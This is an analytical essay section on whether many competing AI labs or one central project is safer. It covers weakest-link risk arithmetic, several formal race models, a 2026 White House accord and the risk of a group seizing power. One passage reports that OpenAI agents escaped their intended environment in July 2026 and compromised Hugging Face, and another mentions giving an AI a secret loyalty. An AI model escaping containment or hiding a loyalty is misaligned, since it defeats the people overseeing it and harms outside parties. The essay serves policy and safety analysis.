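Forethought mentions a version of a central project that would centralise only pretraining and safety testing. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which could adapt them and sell access. Forethought proposes this to limit the project's power, but the arrangement would also pool compute for the largest training runs while leaving cheaper experiments to many groups. Companies working on reasoning or new uses for language models could benefit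 a great deal. A lab trying to replace language models would still need its own compute, which might be harder to get if the central project had bought most of the chips.

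## When one failure can harm everyone

When a candidate vaccine failed in Operation Warp Speed, the programme lost some money and the other candidates carried on. The portfolio argument depends on a failed AI effort likewise losing only its own budget. That is true of a neolab that runs out of money, but not of a lab that builds a powerful system and loses control of it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a small example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a separate company's platform for sharing models. A much worse failure could harm people everywhere and end the other labs' chances too.

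### The best, the first or the worst

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a community's benefit can depend on the sum of its members' efforts, on only the largest contribution (*best-shot*), or on only the smallest (*weakest-link*). The best-shot rule applies, for example, when there is one enormous prize and anybody might win it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both rules with a city's defences. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters, but if it has one wall of uneven height, attackers will come over the lowest part.

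The portfolio argument treats AI as a best-shot problem, but avoiding a catastrophe may be a weakest-link problem. In a race, perhaps only the first system counts. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in each case if each of ten developers has a 5% chance of building a catastrophically unsafe system.

| What decides the outcome | Developers' flaws are independent | All have the same flaw or none does |
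|---|---|---|
| The best system, because safe systems can contain unsafe ones | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| The first system, because it settles what happens next | 5% | 5% |
| The worst system, because one unsafe system is enough | 40% | 5% |

Technical variety is very valuable in the top row and harmful in the bottom row. If any unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, ten different designs create ten separate ways for one to happen.

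The middle row assumes that every lab is equally likely to finish first, but a lab that skips safety work may finish sooner, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns. Suppose nine careful labs each have a 2% chance of building an unsafe system, and one careless lab has a 20% chance. If all ten are equally likely to finish first, the first system has a 3.8% chance of being unsafe. If the careless lab is twice as likely to finish first as each of the others, that chance rises to 5.3%.

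Adding labs also tends to lower the level of care at the least careful one. If each lab's level of care is a random number between 0 and 1, the least careful of two labs averages 0.33 and the least careful of ten averages 0.09. Varian reaches a similar conclusion for people who differ in how hard they find it to take care, but adding more people makes no difference if they are identical.

One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that nobody can leave the work to others. Hirshleifer expected less free riding under this rule than under the best-shot rule, and experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this. But unlike AI developers, the people building a city's wall are not competing to finish their own sections first.

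### The arithmetic of harm

The formula that makes success look likely with many labs also applies to catastrophe. For ten independent labs, each with a 5% risk, it gives the 40% figure (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The next table combines the 5% risk with the earlier example in which each lab has a 10% chance of success. In the table, each lab succeeds, causes a catastrophe or does neither.

| Labs | At least one success | No catastrophe | Success and no catastrophe |
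|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 36% | 32% |

With these numbers, ten labs give the best chance of a good outcome, and each lab beyond that lowers it. If each lab's chance of causing a catastrophe were 1% instead of 5%, the best number would be 23. Even a small risk can therefore limit how many labs are worth having, though the limit disappears if safe systems can contain unsafe ones.

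If each lab's risk stays the same, the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe is lower when part of that risk comes from shared flaws. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a flaw common to all current methods causes a catastrophe, and each lab's own mistakes bring its individual risk up to 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe among ten labs is then 21%, compared with 40% if their risks were independent.

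Shared safety research helps more directly. If one lab finds a way to halve its risk and keeps it secret, the total risk falls only from 40% to 39%. If it tells the other nine and they all use it, the total falls to 22%. Labs have good reason to hide discoveries that make their models stronger, but hiding a safety discovery leaves a lab exposed to accidents at the other labs.

### How rivals affect each other's caution

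So far we have assumed that each lab's risk stays the same when others enter the field. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition might change that risk. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The risk of disaster therefore depends only on the safety level of the team that finishes first, even if another team is less safe.

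Unlike a purely public-spirited group, teams also care who wins. The model represents this with *enmity*, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team is indifferent between its own success and a rival's, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

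$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. As more teams enter, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

The danger is much lower when skill matters more and teams dislike each other less. The table uses the formulas with μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5.

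| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 2.1% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Everyone's skill | 8.1% | 19% | 33% |

More teams usually bring more danger, but in the middle row, where teams know only their own skill, five teams are safer than two. The weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With ten teams this benefit disappears, because even fairly skilled teams start to take risks too. The bottom row is the most dangerous because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks.

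The model leaves out harm by the losers. *Information Hazards in AI Races* includes it and finds that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's conduct matters more to safety relative to the winner's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave people a choice between safe and unsafe development and found that falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe option. Trailing labs may therefore take more risks with safety, even if they also contribute unusual ideas to the field.

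### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

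For example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. The firm that builds AGI first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI can expect −20. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it can expect −16. Both firms therefore race, although each would get 0 if neither did.

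Making the catastrophe ten times as bad would not change that decision, because it would add the same expected loss to racing and to staying out. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that a race can stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability that would take. But the severity of the catastrophe does matter if one firm's withdrawal makes it less likely. If the remaining firm could take more time and cut the risk from 20% to 15%, staying out would be worth −15, slightly better than racing.

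This is why Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors see value in credible commitments. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down as well. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it may also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI less safe. Limiting chips is therefore not always the safest policy in this model, and reducing the number of firms may work better.

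### How much faster racing labs might go

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab devotes a fixed 5% of it to safety research and chooses what share goes to making its models more capable. The rest goes to serving customers.

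When labs slow down, they gain more safety knowledge before they reach each level of capability, and a year of safety research reduces the danger at all later levels by about 64%. But people spend longer living with each dangerous system. In the main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. If they avoid one, a single lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger for a lab to accept it. The danger is a cumulative hazard *H*, related to the probability of catastrophe by *P* = 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ. For a racing lab, the required reduction per month is

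$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is the effect of a head start on the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and an *r* of 0.25%, the first term is 0.75%, which is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The second term, the fear of losing the prize, is 7.5%. A racing lab therefore needs a reduction of about 8.3% to accept a month's delay. Labs that choose one pace together need only 0.25%, because none would lose ground to another.

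| Arrangement | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
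| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capabilities and then chose the strength of the prize to produce that result. The model therefore shows only what a common rule would change if a race took 18 months and was that dangerous.

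A lower starting risk makes the difference much smaller. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no prize, however strong, can explain why labs would race at the assumed pace. The benefit of delay also depends on continued progress in safety research. If labs learned nothing about safety in the extra time, they would not choose to slow down, either when racing or under a common rule.

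The 69 months are not a recommended timetable, because the common rule maximises the labs' final payoffs and ignores what patients, customers and others would gain from having better AI sooner. The rule also nearly halts capability research. The version with a 12-month limit may be a more realistic policy, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Gan holds the industry's total danger at any given pace constant, however many labs there are, so the increase from 53% with two labs to 81% with four comes entirely from how the labs behave. If each new lab also adds danger of its own, each lab may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

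Open source could remove the incentive to race if every lab published each capability discovery immediately, because extra research would then move all labs forward equally. Each lab would compare its share of the benefits with an equal share of the danger, and would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, releases come late and omit a lot, so developers can still gain a head start. The model also leaves out the help that publishing would give foreign rivals. And because it covers only loss of control, it doesn't count the harm that other people might do with the published methods.

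### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four things it asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
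- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord isn't legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and a lab still gains as much as before by getting ahead. But it could reduce risk by making labs use more of their compute for safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe in a three-lab race would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would respond to the added safety by going faster, raising their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. With the same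 safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. The accord does not require such an increase in safety work, however, and the model cannot show how well the accord's audits will work.

A voluntary promise to slow down would achieve less than a rule for every lab. If one of Gan's three labs adopted the slow pace alone, the other two would also slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect, but only by cutting capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop only about 27% as large as a common rule would achieve.

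No Chinese company or neolab signed the accord. Their absence matters much more if any developer can build something catastrophic than if only the leading labs can. The lack of Chinese signatories is also the main political objection to a rule that binds only American firms. Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. But going ahead is risky too. If two countries each accept an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe to avoid falling behind, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%.

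### When rivals might hold back by themselves

Competing firms don't always need a law to restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, a disaster could occur and end both firms' profits.

What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and falls at rate β as its rival's does. If disaster strikes at a constant rate λ once capability is ahead of safety, the results are:

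| Rate of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or restraint |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Raising *g* to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. The firms have less to gain by outpacing safety progress when it is already almost as fast as they can go.

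In the middle range, restraint works only if a firm expects its rival to notice cheating soon enough and respond. With a λ of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, a firm that keeps pace with safety earns 0.400 times its starting rate of profit. A firm that breaks away earns 0.345 if its rival notices at once, but 0.417 if the rival never notices. However, METR's study of Anthropic showed that a lab may have a stronger model for months before outsiders know about it.

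Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about rivals made a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can make restraint possible. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot react, so they can use information about who is ahead only to decide how much risk to take. Labs that can change course can also use information to respond to a rival that breaks its word. The assumption that labs can change course seems closer to the real industry, where development takes years, although a lab close to a decisive breakthrough might have little reason to fear a response.

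Firms in the model share an accurate view of the danger, which real labs don't have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. A rival that believed the danger was small would keep racing, like a firm in the top row of the table. Restraint is also harder to organise among dozens of labs than between two.

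### Why several developers might be safer

Forethought points out that competition can improve safety as well as harm it. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to look for faults in each other's systems. They may publish safety research to appear more responsible, and customers may choose the safer product if they can tell which one it is.

But rivals would have to be very good at finding each other's faults to offset the added risk from having more systems. If each of nine competitors had an independent 22% chance of noticing a lab's dangerous flaw in time, together they would catch about 89% of such flaws. Ten labs, each starting with a 5% risk, would then have a combined risk of about 5%, the same as one unchecked lab. If the competitors shared so many blind spots that they caught only as many flaws as two independent checkers, the combined risk would be 27%.

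Different designs also help if one lab's safe system can detect or stop another's unsafe one. A single project would have no such backup if its whole approach were flawed. But it might protect its models better against theft, since it could have more money and government help. Forethought thinks a single project would also attract more determined attackers, so the overall effect on security is unclear.

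The strongest argument for having several projects is that they make it harder for a small group to seize power. This risk remains even if an AI system is safe, because a safe system could still do what a dictator wanted. With only one project, fewer people could expose wrongdoing, and no competitor would have similar technology. Someone could more easily give the project's AI a secret loyalty without outsiders discovering it, which would make it easier for a small group to take power.

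How much weight this deserves depends on which systems determine the outcome. Suppose a permanent seizure of power would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, a single project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is no risk of a seizure of power with ten projects.

| Which systems matter, and how competition affects them | Risk of catastrophe with ten projects | One project is worse if its risk of a seizure of power exceeds |
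|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe system is enough, and labs are no less careful | 40% | 37% |
| Only the first system matters, and racing doubles each lab's risk | 10% | 5% |
| Only the first system matters, and labs are no less careful | 5% | 0% |

The case for many independent developers is stronger if safe systems can reliably contain unsafe ones. It is weakest when any developer can cause a catastrophe alone, competition makes them all hurry, and extra time would produce much better safety methods. A merger of Western labs would help less if it led China to speed up, as Forethought thinks it might. Some of the risk comes from the number of projects and some from their speed, which a common rule could reduce without putting one group in charge of every lab.
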